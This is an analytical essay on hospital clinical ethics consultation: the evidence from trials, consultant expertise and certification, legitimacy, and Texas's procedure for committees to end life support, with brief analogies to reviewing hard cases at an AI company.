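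The reviews differ mainly in which types of study they included. Most of Au's 16 studies cannot have been randomized trials, since the Cochrane search found only four. Without randomization, patients who receive a consultation may differ from those who do not, for example because their families are more willing to discuss stopping treatment. The Cochrane reviewers also declined to average the results on ICU stays, which ranged from nine days shorter to no difference. In *Ethicists Have More Evidence That Consults Are Effective, But Outcomes Inconsistent* (2018), Au concludes that "there may be benefit, and there is low signal for harm." That seems fair about the benefits but less so about the harms, because the effect on deaths is uncertain.

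### What staff and families think

People who have been through a consultation usually speak well of it. In the 2003 trial, 92% of staff and 87% of patients' relatives or other representatives found it helpful, but more than a quarter of both groups found it stressful. About 81% of staff and 71% of the families agreed with the decision. Since only people who had a consultation could rate it, these figures don't show whether they were better off than people without one.

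Andereck and colleagues could make that comparison because they asked everyone about the quality of care. According to the Cochrane review, 86% of staff gave high ratings with consultation and 81% without it, compared with 75% and 84% of patients and families. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reviewers suggest that families may rate consultations lower because they take place in painful situations. That explanation doesn't work well here, because patients were randomly assigned and the families without a consultant were in equally painful situations. The reviewers' other suggestion, that a service the hospital provides may tend to satisfy the hospital's staff, is more troubling.

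Few researchers have studied whether ethics consultation improves hospital decisions. Crico, Sanchini and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, found 29 publications that assessed committees or proposed ways to do so. Only 10% of those publications sought the views of patients and families.

Interviews can at least show what users value. For *The VALUE Study*, Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 staff at the Gemelli hospital in Rome who had used its consultation service in the previous two years. Emotional support came up in 71% of the interviews, although staff seldom requested a consultation for that reason. Many said that sharing a decision relieved their fear of legal trouble or of failing the patient. They also credited the consultant with bringing out views that hospital hierarchies tend to suppress, especially those of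 nurses. Communication with the family came up in 68% of interviews, compared with 25% for communication with the patient.

These interviews suggest how consultation might help, but they cannot show how often it does. The researchers belong to the university that supplies the consultants, and they recruited a convenience sample of people who had already used the service. They also acknowledge that some themes came up often because they had asked about them. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three US academic medical centers, some of whom considered ethics committees unhelpful and avoided them. A survey of satisfied users would miss these clinicians and the patients whose cases they never brought to a committee.

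### Trials of related interventions

Two recent European trials covered some of the outcomes that the consultation trials left out, but neither tested case consultation.

In *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025) studied monthly staff discussions at a Swedish university hospital. Colleagues with some ethics training led the hour-long sessions, in which staff talked through a difficult situation from their own work. The researchers randomly assigned five wards to hold the discussions for six months and four to carry on as before. Only 58 people completed the questionnaires at all three points, fewer than the 70 the researchers had calculated they needed.

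Moral distress did not differ significantly between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 432, the average score fell from 72 to 67 in wards with discussions and rose from 65 to 66 in the others. Staff reported little distress at the start, which left little room for improvement, and a trial this small could have missed a modest effect.

Staff in the discussion wards rated the ethical climate higher, meaning how openly colleagues talked about ethical questions and how far they shared values. Their average rose from 41.0 to 43.9 out of 60, while the average in the other wards fell from 39.2 to 36.8. Almost half of the growth in the gap came from the decline in the comparison wards. The researchers also seem to have analyzed the staff as separate individuals, although they had randomized whole wards. Colleagues on one ward share a manager and a workload, so their answers tend to be similar, and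 treating those answers as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

At Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, psychologists coached doctors for four months on leading their teams through ethical decisions (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024, *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*). The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which ten departments began the coaching at different times in random order and those still waiting served as the comparison. It mainly tested whether the coaching led doctors to write more orders not to intubate or resuscitate patients whom at least two clinicians thought were receiving excessive treatment.

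The trial needed 605 such patients, but the analysis included only 83. Doctors wrote orders for 11 of 37 patients (29.7%) with coaching and 9 of 46 (19.6%) without it. The published odds ratio is 4.24, with a confidence interval of 4.21 to 4.27. No analysis of 20 orders can be that precise, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.7. A later analysis of 6,614 patients is more credible. In that group, doctors wrote orders for 3.4% of patients with coaching and 1.9% without it. But the researchers added this analysis only after too few patients had qualified for the original one, and more orders are an improvement only if the patients would have wanted them.

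Unlike the Swedish discussions, the coaching did not change how staff rated the ethical climate. The two trials give little reason to expect general ethics support to reliably improve a ward's ethical climate or its decisions.

In the Ghent study, doctors and nurses could flag patients anonymously through an electronic alert, but they flagged far fewer than expected. When the researchers asked why, 44% of nurses and 28% of doctors mentioned a fear of blaming doctors, and 43% of nurses doubted that an alert would change anything for the patient. A request-based ethics service also depends on doctors and nurses to speak up, usually under their own names.

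### When consultation is mandatory

If staff hesitate to ask for an ethics consultation, a hospital can require one. Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan began doing so in 2013 before withdrawing any patient's life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 such patients through 2020. Between the first two years and the last three, conflicts between family and clinicians fell from 59% to 40% of cases among patients with neurological conditions, and from 45% to 31% among other patients. The time between consultation and withdrawal also fell, from about five days to two and a half for neurological patients and from 3.6 days to 2.1 for the rest.

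The researchers believe the policy played a pivotal role in these changes but concede that a causal claim would require a control group. Every patient in the study had a consultation, so the figures show how cases changed under the policy but not how they compared with cases outside it. Taiwan had also revised its law on withdrawing treatment in 2013, and staff may have become used to the new procedure. Consultations increased every year, and the consultants began to approach some patients before anyone had made a formal request. If the additional cases were easier, the share with conflicts would have fallen even if the consultants had resolved no conflicts. The consultation team also decided whether a case had involved a conflict.

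Faster withdrawal raises the same question as shorter stays in Schneiderman's trials. Only 254 of the 1,150 patients had expressed any wishes about end-of-life care. For the others, families and clinicians had to infer what the patient would have wanted, and nobody could check whether they were right. The head of the consultation team was sometimes one of the two specialists who had to certify that a patient's condition was terminal. This may have saved time, but it also meant the person guiding the discussion had helped make withdrawal possible.

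*Impacts of mandatory clinical ethics consultation on resource utilization and ethical conflicts* (2025) covers medical and surgical ICUs. It too compares different kinds of patients under a mandatory policy, so it cannot show what the policy itself achieved.

Some clinicians object to mandatory ethics consultation. In *The wide variability in ethics consult mandates*, Kirkpatrick argues that hospitals generally let physicians decide when to consult other specialists and that ethics should be no different. He would rather teach staff when a consultation might help. But a physician in a dispute with a family may prefer that nobody else examine it, and physicians rarely have such a personal reason to avoid calling a cardiologist.

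### Is a good process enough?

In response to this weak evidence, Ellen Fox, who led the national survey of US hospitals, says in *Ethicists Have More Evidence That Consults Are Effective, But Outcomes Inconsistent* that "outcomes may not be the best thing to evaluate." Studies of effectiveness are expensive and need expertise that most hospitals lack. Outcomes that are easy to measure, such as the satisfaction of whoever requested the consultation, can also reward the wrong behavior, because a consultant who wants high scores from physicians will learn not to contradict them. Fox would prefer most services to show that they meet accepted standards, for example by documenting their cases properly. Au and colleagues also propose measuring process.

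Process measures have clear advantages. An auditor can check whether a consultant visited the patient, spoke to the family and identified the right decision-maker. Some of these steps matter even when they don't change the decision, because a patient's husband, for example, has a claim to be heard. The national survey found that many hospitals neglect these basics, so process measures would give them something specific to improve.

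But a good process can still end in a bad decision. Suppose the consultant in the ventilator case meets every standard, and a month later a relative finds a document in which the patient refused life support. An audit would find no fault with the consultant's conduct, although the hospital had treated the patient against her wishes for weeks. The professionals who write the standards also carry out the consultations. Unless someone tests whether following the standards leads to better decisions, high compliance shows mainly that consultants follow their own profession's recommendations.

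Beyond process, Fox also advises services to show that people want consultations and that consultations help the organization in other ways, such as by making care more efficient or protecting the hospital's reputation. Demand is somewhat informative, and Fox regards a very low number of requests as a warning sign. But a service could be popular because it reliably sides with the people who call it. Efficiency and reputation are outcomes, but they matter more to the hospital than to the patient.

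Hospitals can judge ethics consultation by more than its procedure or crude measures such as ICU days. Bell and colleagues argue that disagreement about values does not make every outcome arbitrary. A decision is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or prevents a harm that patients and clinicians both want to avoid. The Cochrane reviewers note that researchers studying end-of-life discussions have already measured whether patients received the care they wanted. A trial of ethics consultation could do the same for patients with documented wishes, which would come much closer to testing the decision than any trial so far. It would leave out the many patients who never recorded their wishes, and it would not help when the dispute is about whether to honor a wish.

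### What each form of consultation can claim

Most hospitals offer ethics consultation on request, and the only trial evidence for this model comes from 62 patients in Taiwan. Supporters can fairly claim that most users find it helpful and that it may make agreement more likely, but not that it leads to better decisions. An AI company that copied the model would have a reasonable way to discuss hard cases, but no proof that it resolves them well. Like hospitals, the company would also miss cases that nobody dares to raise.

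Larger trials have tested proactive consultation, and the results varied with what triggered it. When nurses looked for conflicts and researchers then offered help, patients who died spent less time in intensive care. This evidence is moderately good by the field's standards, but whether the shorter stays were a benefit depends on what those patients wanted. When consultation started simply because a patient had spent five days in intensive care, it made no measurable difference. For an institution that wants to search for cases, signs of an actual disagreement look like a better trigger than time spent in intensive care, though this rests on a comparison between separate trials.

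No controlled evidence supports mandatory consultation. A large hospital in Kaohsiung kept such a policy going for years, and conflicts became less common during that time. A mandate also brings in cases that staff might otherwise have kept to themselves, which is an advantage even if its effect on decisions is unknown. To measure that effect, hospitals could introduce a mandate in one department at a time, in random order, as the Ghent researchers did with their coaching.

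## Are ethics consultants experts?

In the ventilator case, the consultant advised the physicians not to withdraw treatment on Friday. They know far more medicine than she does and might reasonably ask what she knows that they don't. The answer depends on the meaning of "ethics expertise", which can refer to at least four skills.

| Skill | In the ventilator case | How someone else could check it |
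|---|---|---|
| Knowing the right answer | Knowing whether the patient ought to be kept alive | No agreed test |
| Reasoning well about values | Noticing that "futile" contains a judgment about which lives are worth prolonging | Look for gaps and inconsistencies in the argument |
| Knowing law, policy and past cases | Knowing who may decide for an unconscious patient | Look up the sources |
| Running a fair conversation | Making sure the husband can finish his sentences | Watch the meeting or ask the people who attended |

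David Adams, quoted in Shea's *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* (2024), found almost nobody in the literature defending the claim that consultants know the right answer. ASBH claims only that they have the other three skills. Under its draft standards, consultants should know ethical theory, health law and hospital policy, and be able to analyze cases and lead discussions. The standards describe the best decision as one that fits the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgment, within legal and institutional limits. A consultant can help people reach such a decision without having a better moral sense than they do.

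### The skeptics

Scofield argues in *What Is Medical Ethics Consultation?* (2008) that the field has no clear boundaries, so nobody can tell when a consultant has overstepped them. He adds that consultants pass for professionals although they have no code of ethics, accreditation or license, and that nothing ensures they are competent. Part of this is out of date. ASBH now has a code of ethics and a certification exam, though there is still no license.

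The complaint about boundaries is less dated. In his notes, Scofield quotes a critic named King, who thought ASBH's first report on competencies had failed at its central task of describing the work as something only people with the right education could and should do. A social worker can run a family meeting, and a lawyer can explain who may decide for an unconscious patient. A hospital may still want one service that does both and can also analyze the values at stake, but that makes the consultant a useful generalist, a more modest title than "expert."

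Engelhardt (2011) makes a deeper objection in *Core Competencies for Health Care Ethics Consultants*. People disagree about abortion, euthanasia and much else. To settle such a dispute by argument, they would need to share some basic premises and a way of weighing them. Any argument for one set of premises either assumes its conclusion, goes in a circle or never ends. Engelhardt thinks Western philosophers once escaped this problem by appealing to God's point of view, and that secular ethicists have given up that appeal without finding a replacement.

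Engelhardt concludes that a secular consultant can be an expert only in the ethics that law and public policy have established in a particular place. In his view, consultants are "quasi-lawyers" who explain the rules, help the hospital manage legal risk and mediate disputes. He considers anything else they say personal opinion and wants them to admit this to the people they advise. He also doubts that ASBH can speak for the field. Only about 60 of its roughly 1,600 members commented on the 2011 edition of its competencies, when about 29,000 people were doing consultations.

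The low response is little evidence of whether the standards are good. The argument from disagreement is stronger, but it doesn't show that all moral reasoning is equally good. A consultant can point out that the physicians have misunderstood what the husband said, or that they would reject their own argument if the patient were a child. The consultant doesn't need an ultimate foundation for ethics to do this. But such corrections help only people who already share some values, and the husband and the physicians might reason flawlessly and still disagree.

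Engelhardt's conclusion would be more damaging for an AI company than for a hospital. Hospital consultants can draw on decades of court decisions and professional guidelines about life support. When an AI company's own rules don't settle a borderline use, there is often no law that settles it either. If consultants are experts only in established rules, they can help least with the cases an AI company would most want to send them.

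### Expertise without authority over the answer

Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, who were among the principal writers of ASBH's competencies, accept much of the skeptics' premise. In a passage that Shea quotes, they write that moral truth is in a deep sense "irrelevant" to ethics consultation, and that consultants should usually ask who gets to decide. Aulisio's example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a lifesaving blood transfusion. The consultant doesn't have to judge whether the patient's beliefs are true, because the patient has a right to refuse treatment even if they are false.

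Shea replies that this position isn't neutral, because a nearly absolute right to refuse treatment is itself a moral commitment, and some religious traditions reject it. He makes the same point about consultants who won't name the best option but will list the permissible ones, since calling an option impermissible is also a contested moral judgment.

Shea is right that a consultant can't avoid moral commitments altogether, but some commitments are much more widely shared than others. A consultant who rules out one of five options makes a smaller claim than one who picks the best, and more people will probably accept it. This approach helps least when the parties disagree about what is permissible, as in the ventilator case, where a consultant can't list the acceptable options without taking a side.

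In *An Ethics Expertise for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Rasmussen (2011) describes skeptics who argue that consultation is legitimate only if consultants have expertise in moral matters, which they take to mean knowing a single moral truth that applies to everyone. The skeptics consider it absurd, or worse, to claim that professional training gives anyone that knowledge, so they conclude that the field is illegitimate. In response, Rasmussen separates this "moral expertise" from "ethics expertise," which includes knowing how moral arguments work, what objections they face and where professional opinion has settled. A consultant with ethics expertise can give advice that depends on the premises a person starts from, but should call in someone else, such as a religious authority, when the consultant no longer understands those premises well enough.

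This narrower claim is easier to check. Rasmussen cites Michael Cholbi's "credentials problem," which is that people who lack moral knowledge can't tell whether a supposed moral expert has it. They can more easily tell whether a consultant has described a policy correctly or overlooked an objection.

### Can a consultant still recommend?

ASBH has become more cautious about recommendations. According to *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018), ASBH's 1998 report let consultants share their own moral judgment of a case if they labeled it as personal. The 2011 edition warned that recommending one of several acceptable options would be authoritarian.

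Gasparetto and colleagues think this confuses advice with orders. A heart specialist recommends treatments without taking the decision away from anyone, and they see no reason why an ethics consultant can't do the same. They want consultants to treat the parties fairly and be open about their arguments, but not to be indifferent to the values at stake or the outcome. The comparison is imperfect, because patients and doctors mostly agree on what counts as a healthy heart.

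Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, go further and argue that consultants should give directive counsel aimed at the patient's health, while respecting the patient's authority to refuse. They define health as the "well-working of the organism as a whole." It's hard to see how this definition would settle the ventilator case, where the patient's body keeps working with help but she will never wake up. They also say assisted suicide seems to violate the standards of medicine, which many physicians would dispute. Directive advice would depend on which consultant was on duty, so families would need to know that consultant's views in advance.

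A consultant can make a recommendation without claiming to know the right answer if she states her premises. In the ventilator case, she could say that hospital policy gives the decision to the surrogate, that the husband appears faithful to his wife's values, and that if both are true the physicians should not withdraw treatment on Friday. The physicians can then challenge any step. Her expertise covers the policy and the reasoning, but not the underlying judgment that surrogates should have this power. People may not feel free to reject advice from someone the hospital calls an expert, which is partly a question of legitimacy.

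*Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports a survey of staff at one academic medical center. Those who had used the ethics service but would not use it again complained of a lack of specific guidance and of uneven expertise among consultants. One comment was that the service "just rubberstamps decisions made by surgeons."

### Do consultants agree with each other?

If consultants share a body of expertise, they should handle the same case similarly. Very few researchers have tested this, and no study discussed here gives a reliable rate of agreement.

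In the classic 1993 study, which Rasmussen discusses, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking compared ethics consultants' recommendations about prolonging life in a persistent vegetative state, the condition Helga Wanglie had. The recommendations varied so much that Fox and Stocking conceded the result "may be troubling at first," although they denied that variation proves a lack of expertise. They have a point, since experts in many fields disagree, but the variation still matters to a patient's family if her treatment depends on which consultant takes the case.

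In *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2008), Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues gave one case to two teams, one American and one Japanese, each made up of a physician and an ethicist. The patient was a 92-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who could no longer swallow and kept pulling out her feeding tube. Her hospital wanted to place a tube directly into her stomach. The daughter-in-law who had cared for her opposed this, but a grandson living abroad would have allowed it.

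Both teams tried to build a consensus, but their recommendations differed. The Americans advised comfort care only and wanted to contact the grandson, who they thought had the stronger legal standing. The Japanese team treated the daughter-in-law as the decision-maker and advised exploring ways to feed the patient by mouth, combined with an intravenous drip. The American physician thought a surgically placed tube was pointless. His first reason was "I would not want this, number one," and his second was the medical evidence. ASBH warns consultants against letting their own values influence a case in this way.

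With only four participants, the study can't show how often consultants disagree. The researchers told each team to imagine the case in its own country, so different laws and medical customs could explain much of the difference in their recommendations. One of the Japanese participants had also handled only about five cases. The study does show that two teams can use the same facilitation method and recommend different treatments.

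*Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* (Nagao, Kadooka and Asai, 2014) compared a consultation team with the clients who had asked for its help. The two groups gave different reasons for their judgments, and the clients relied more on practical circumstances. This suggests that consultants add something to a discussion, but it does not show that another team would have added the same thing.

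Boards that review projects in advance have a better method for testing consistency. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how the body that coordinates England's 67 research ethics committees sends one project to several committees and compares the minutes. Hospitals could do the same with old consultation cases. Rasmussen suggests that a fair test would check whether consultants reject the same options, find a similar range of options acceptable and ask for the same missing information. Requiring the same final recommendation would penalize consultants for disagreeing when several answers are acceptable.

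### Training, certification and evaluation

ASBH's draft competencies cover nine areas of knowledge, from moral theory to the beliefs of the local community. Everyone on a consultation team needs a basic grasp of all nine, and at least one member needs advanced knowledge of each. The basic level isn't very demanding, since a consultant can reach it through conferences, week-long courses, journal clubs or private reading. ASBH has since published the final edition, which it presents as a way to have ethics work recognized as skilled practice and not just opinion.

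ASBH also runs the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) certification. Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues report in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* that 138 candidates took the first exam in November 2018. ASBH's review course covers ethical issues and concepts, health systems and law, the clinical context, and local institutions and policies. The page for candidates, *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, offers a practice test of 50 multiple-choice questions similar in type to those on the real exam.

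Such an exam can test whether candidates know the rules and, to some extent, whether they can apply them to a case, but not whether they would notice that a frightened husband has stopped talking. ASBH had earlier developed a portfolio review (Fox, 2016, *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*), which seems better suited to judging how someone handles real cases. Early on, the certification program had received 225 applications and certified 209 people, according to *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults*. Applicants were probably among the better-trained consultants, so the high proportion certified doesn't prove that the exam is easy.

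Most consultants have little formal training in ethics. Fox reports that in the 2000 survey of US hospitals, 5% of consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The follow-up survey found no change in consultants' level of education. It also found that 61.1% of hospitals don't routinely assess their consultants' competence, and that the share formally evaluating their ethics service had fallen from 28.0% to 19.1%.

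The follow-up predates the first certification exam, so we can't tell from it whether certification has helped. But ASBH had published two editions of its competencies by then, and hospitals were checking their services less than before, so written standards haven't been enough to make hospitals check whether their consultants meet them. Fox had already warned that standards written by academics at large teaching hospitals might not suit the typical hospital, whose service may never need advanced skills.

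### What would a reviewer of AI cases need to know?

In the ventilator case, the consultant could leave the decision largely to the husband. When the rural clinics ask to use a model to sort messages, nobody in the conversation represents the patients, so identifying who has the right to decide resolves much less. Someone still has to judge whether the risk to the patients is acceptable.

For that reason, a reviewer of AI cases would need to reason well about values even more than a hospital consultant does. She would have to explain, for example, whether faster help for most patients can justify a longer wait for a few whom the model misjudges. She would also need to know the company's rules and past decisions, although a new service would have few precedents. Skill in running a conversation would help her find out how the clinics really work and get sales and safety staff to state their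 concerns openly. She wouldn't need to know the right answer, and the company should be wary of any candidate who claims to.

She could have all these skills and still not know how the model behaves. In hospitals, ASBH expects consultants to understand the usual course of common illnesses, and the staff whom Masilla and colleagues interviewed in Rome wanted consultants to have even more medical knowledge. Of the five who gave a clear view on which profession the consultant should come from, three thought that only a physician should do the job. An AI reviewer would similarly need to understand how models fail, how well tests predict performance in real use, what safeguards can prevent, and whether anyone would notice a failure. For the clinics' request, she would also need advice from someone who has triaged patients.

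ASBH's team model could work for AI review, since no single reviewer would have to master every subject. ASBH also tells consultants who are clinicians to leave medical advice to the treating team, and AI reviewers could similarly leave testing to the company's engineers. But the reviewers would still need to know enough to question the results. For example, a model that ranks 98% of messages correctly could still miss every message describing a heart attack if those make up only one in a thousand.

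## What makes a consultation legitimate?

A consultation is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the consultant's role in the decision, even when they dislike the result. In the ventilator case, even if the consultant were right about everything, the husband could still ask why someone on the hospital's payroll has any say in whether his wife lives. The consultant's training means she knows more than he does about policy and moral argument, but that knowledge doesn't give her a right to a role in the decision.

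Supporters of consultation give five reasons to consider it legitimate: the parties agreed to take part, the outcome is only advice, the procedure was fair, everyone affected had a voice or a representative, and the consultant gave reasons that others can examine. In most hospital cases, the advisory status matters most. If the husband thinks the consultant is biased, he can ignore her, which limits the harm she can do. His consent does less to make the consultation legitimate than it seems to, because he accepted a month's delay when the physicians were planning to stop the ventilator on Friday, and people agree to many things to avoid something worse.

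Fair procedure matters most when nobody can show which answer is right. *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2016), by the law professor Thaddeus Pope, recounts how doctors, lawyers and ethicists tried for years to define "futile" treatment. By the mid-1990s many had given up and turned to rules about who should review a dispute and how. Five critical care associations have since endorsed that approach, on the grounds that these disputes involve "contested value judgments." A fair procedure would give the husband a reason to accept a decision he still thinks is wrong. But the procedure has to actually be fair, and critics doubt that hospital procedures are.

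### Can a hospital's own consultants be independent?

Consultants may need to contradict the hospital that employs them. *Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (Pope, 2009) argues that ethics committees consist overwhelmingly of people who work directly or indirectly for the institution whose decisions they review, which exposes them to bias and even corruption. But insiders can reach the bedside within hours, and a reluctant surgeon may talk more freely to a colleague than to a stranger. Few people object to hospitals paying pharmacists to catch physicians' mistakes, but a consultant who gives in to pressure may leave no error as visible as a wrong dose.

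Patients and families often have little part in ethics consultations, and most US hospitals don't require anyone to tell them beforehand. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* describes a discussion between ethicists and health professionals that includes the patient or family "in some cases." A husband who doesn't know about a consultation can't correct a mistake about his wife's wishes, and the physicians may already have agreed on a position by the time they approach him. Hospitals can reply that some questions concern only the staff, and that the family keeps its right to decide whatever the staff discuss, but this reply is weak when the discussion is about the patient's treatment.

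The proceedings are also confidential, which protects the patient and lets a nurse speak frankly about her superiors. Pope himself considers publicity a drawback of resolving medical disputes in court. But confidentiality also makes poor decisions hard to detect, especially since ethics services, as Fox has pointed out, operate with little oversight. A hospital could give the family full reasons and publish anonymous summaries for everyone else, though if it has only three cases a year, neighbors might recognize the patient from a summary.

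Finally, there is usually no appeal. Defenders can say that advice doesn't need one, because the husband can reject it, ask for another consultant or go to court. This is a good answer as long as the advice isn't binding. But Pope argues in a 2009 article that committees often make the decision in practice, for example when an unconscious patient has no friends or relatives who could reject the advice on the patient's behalf.

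### How Texas turned advice into a ruling

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gave hospital committees much more power. Suppose the ventilator patient had been in a Texas hospital in 2000. Her physicians refuse to continue treatment and refer the dispute to an ethics or medical committee that may not include the attending physician. The hospital gives her husband at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting. He may attend, but the law doesn't specify whether he may bring a lawyer or ask questions. The committee usually deliberates in private and then gives him a written explanation of its decision.

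If the committee agrees with the physicians, they must make a reasonable effort to transfer her to someone willing to treat her, and the ventilator stays on in the meantime. Ten days after the husband receives the explanation, the hospital may withdraw the ventilator without his consent. A judge can extend the deadline only if another provider is reasonably likely to accept her. According to Pope, under the dominant reading of the law, the judge may not consider whether the committee was right.

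The procedure gets its power from legal immunity, because physicians who follow the steps face no civil or criminal liability and no professional discipline. Hospitals don't have to use it, and the committee never orders anyone to stop treatment. Without such protection, Pope notes, physicians generally keep providing treatment they consider inappropriate because they fear the legal consequences of stopping. In practice, that fear gives families a veto, which a committee's agreement removes.

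The search for another hospital is a weak safeguard. When Texas Children's Hospital wanted to stop treating a baby named Sun Hudson, it contacted 40 facilities with newborn intensive care units, and all refused. In December 2016 only three health care providers were on the state's list of organizations willing to consider a transfer or help arrange one. In 2011 the parents of Jordan Allen, a 14-year-old with an inoperable brain tumor, did find a place for him five days into the waiting period. But a hospital's refusal to accept a patient after another hospital's committee has ruled is poor evidence that the ruling was correct.

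### Pope's case against the original law

Pope asks whether the Texas procedure that let physicians stop life support without consent was fair by the due process standards US courts have developed, and finds it "far more efficient than it is fair." He takes no position on whether physicians should ever have that power.

Pope's most serious complaint is that the hospital judged its own case. In a survey of 200 Texas hospitals, more than half had a separate committee for these disputes. Half of those committees had five or fewer members, most consisted entirely of physicians and administrators, and hardly any included someone from the community. Pope quotes the Harvard professor Robert Truog, who called this "hardly an impartial tribunal."

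The hospital may also have money at stake. At Memorial Hermann in Houston, the committee heard 34 disputes between 2000 and 2013 and sided with the physicians in 30. The hospital eventually stopped treatment for 15 patients, at least seven of whom were uninsured. These numbers might lead a family to suspect that money influenced the decisions, but they don't prove it, since uninsured patients may arrive sicker.

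The case of Kalilah Roberson-Reese, at the same hospital, raised further suspicions. She needed a ventilator after a cesarean section, and when her breathing tube fell out, the lack of oxygen caused serious brain damage. She had exhausted her Medicaid benefits. Within days the hospital began the process that could end her treatment. A court petition alleged that her mother learned on a Friday of a committee meeting the following Monday. Even if every committee member acted honestly, the hospital was reviewing a patient whose death could limit its costs and its exposure to a lawsuit.

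Pope also objects to the short notice, the thin explanations and the lack of criteria. A relative could hardly obtain the medical records, find an independent expert and prepare an argument in 48 hours. Some hospitals wrote several pages of reasons, but one used a preprinted form with no space for any. The law did not define inappropriate treatment. Its drafters had turned to procedure because nobody could agree on a definition, so the omission was partly deliberate. Pope replies that legislators can still rule out bad reasons, such as the patient's race, and list relevant factors without claiming that those factors settle every case.

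Pope's most telling comparison is with how hospitals treat their own physicians. Under a 1986 federal law, a hospital that wants immunity from damages when it restricts a doctor's privileges must provide adequate notice and a fair hearing. A court can then check whether the hospital followed fair procedures and had substantial evidence for its decision, but it doesn't decide the matter again. Surgeons who might lose access to an operating room had better safeguards than patients whose lives were at stake, and Pope wants patients to have the same protection.

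Supporters of the law compare it with what came before. "Before ethics committees, it was up to the doctor," a physician named Pickell told the Texas Medical Association, adding that committees had provided more time and space for discussion. *Due Process Protections in the Texas Advance Directives Act* (2021), a paper by the advocacy group Texas Alliance for Life, counts twelve requirements that a physician must meet to gain immunity. In a court brief that the group joined, the state's Catholic bishops called the framework balanced and said it respected the patient's dignity and the clinician's conscience. Another group in the brief had opposed the law before changing its mind.

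It is reasonable to want some procedure, since physicians have consciences too, and a rule that families always win could force nurses to carry out treatment they believe is cruel. But a long list of requirements doesn't help much if none of them provides an independent decision-maker.

### The Tinslee Lewis case

Tinslee Lewis was born prematurely in February 2019 with a rare heart defect and severe lung disease. She spent her first months at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth, where she came to depend on a ventilator. Her physicians concluded that she would not recover and that treatment was causing her pain. Her mother, Trinity Lewis, wanted the treatment to continue. In October 2019 the hospital's ethics committee sided with the physicians, and the hospital planned to withdraw life support on November 10.

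A judge temporarily blocked the withdrawal. Another judge ruled for the hospital in January 2020, but the treatment continued during an appeal. In July the Fort Worth Court of Appeals ruled for the mother. It held that a private hospital using this law was exercising a state power, so the constitutional right to due process applied, and that she had shown a probable right to relief. The Texas Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not strike down the law, but it made the immunity look much less secure. *A (Currently) Useless but Much Needed Tool for Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, a law review article, defends the purpose of the Texas procedure but similarly concludes that it failed constitutional requirements as it stood.

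Tinslee went home in April 2022, aged three. Her survival doesn't settle whether the committee was wrong, because its judgment concerned her suffering as well as her chances. It does show that a mistaken decision could have ended her life if her mother had not found lawyers within ten days. The case also supports the hospitals' complaint about courts. The appeal lasted until more than eight months after the planned withdrawal, and if the physicians were right about her pain, the delay prolonged it.

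### What changed in 2023

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) rewrote the procedure for patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions. According to the House Research Organization's *Amending provisions related to life-sustaining care and DNR orders* (2023), no witness opposed the bill at its House committee hearing. Those who spoke for it included representatives of nurses, the Catholic bishops and Texas Right to Life, which helps families find transfers.

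| | Original law | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Family's role | May attend | May bring close relatives and up to four others, including a lawyer, and respond to the physicians |
| Criteria | None | Five listed considerations; no judgment on quality of life |
| Explanation | Written, with no required detail | Must include the committee's reasoning |
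| Time to find another provider | 10 days | 25 days |
| Committee members | The hospital chooses, but not the attending physician | No change |
| Court review | Extension of time only | No change |

The committee must now consider whether treatment would prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, fit the prevailing standard of care or contradict the patient's documented wishes. In the ventilator case, the physicians' real reason is that survival without awareness does not benefit the patient, which sounds very much like a judgment on her quality of life. Under these criteria, they would have to argue instead that the ventilator only prolongs her dying or falls outside the standard of care. A determined committee could probably still reach the same result, but it would have to give reasons that the husband's lawyer could challenge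 at the meeting.

The amendments also make transfers more realistic. The hospital must generally place a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube in the stomach if doing so would make another facility more likely to accept the patient, the procedure is medically appropriate, and the surrogate consents. But the two faults that Pope considered most serious remain. The hospital still chooses who sits on the committee, and no court may review the substance of the committee's decision.

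### How often do hospitals use the law?

The best data on outcomes are old and come from the survey of 200 hospitals, where committees reviewed 256 disputes during the law's first five years. The families of 71 patients agreed to stop treatment, 78 patients died before the waiting period ended and 30 transferred. Many hospitals evidently hesitated to use their power to stop treatment. After the waiting period, hospitals stopped treatment for 33 patients but continued it for 45, even though their committees had ruled against it.

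Later surveys by the Texas Hospital Association found only 30 uses at 202 hospitals between 2007 and 2012. Pope extrapolates to about 15 uses a year statewide, with treatment withdrawn in about five of them. He doubts that the sample was representative, since Memorial Hermann alone averaged more than two cases a year.

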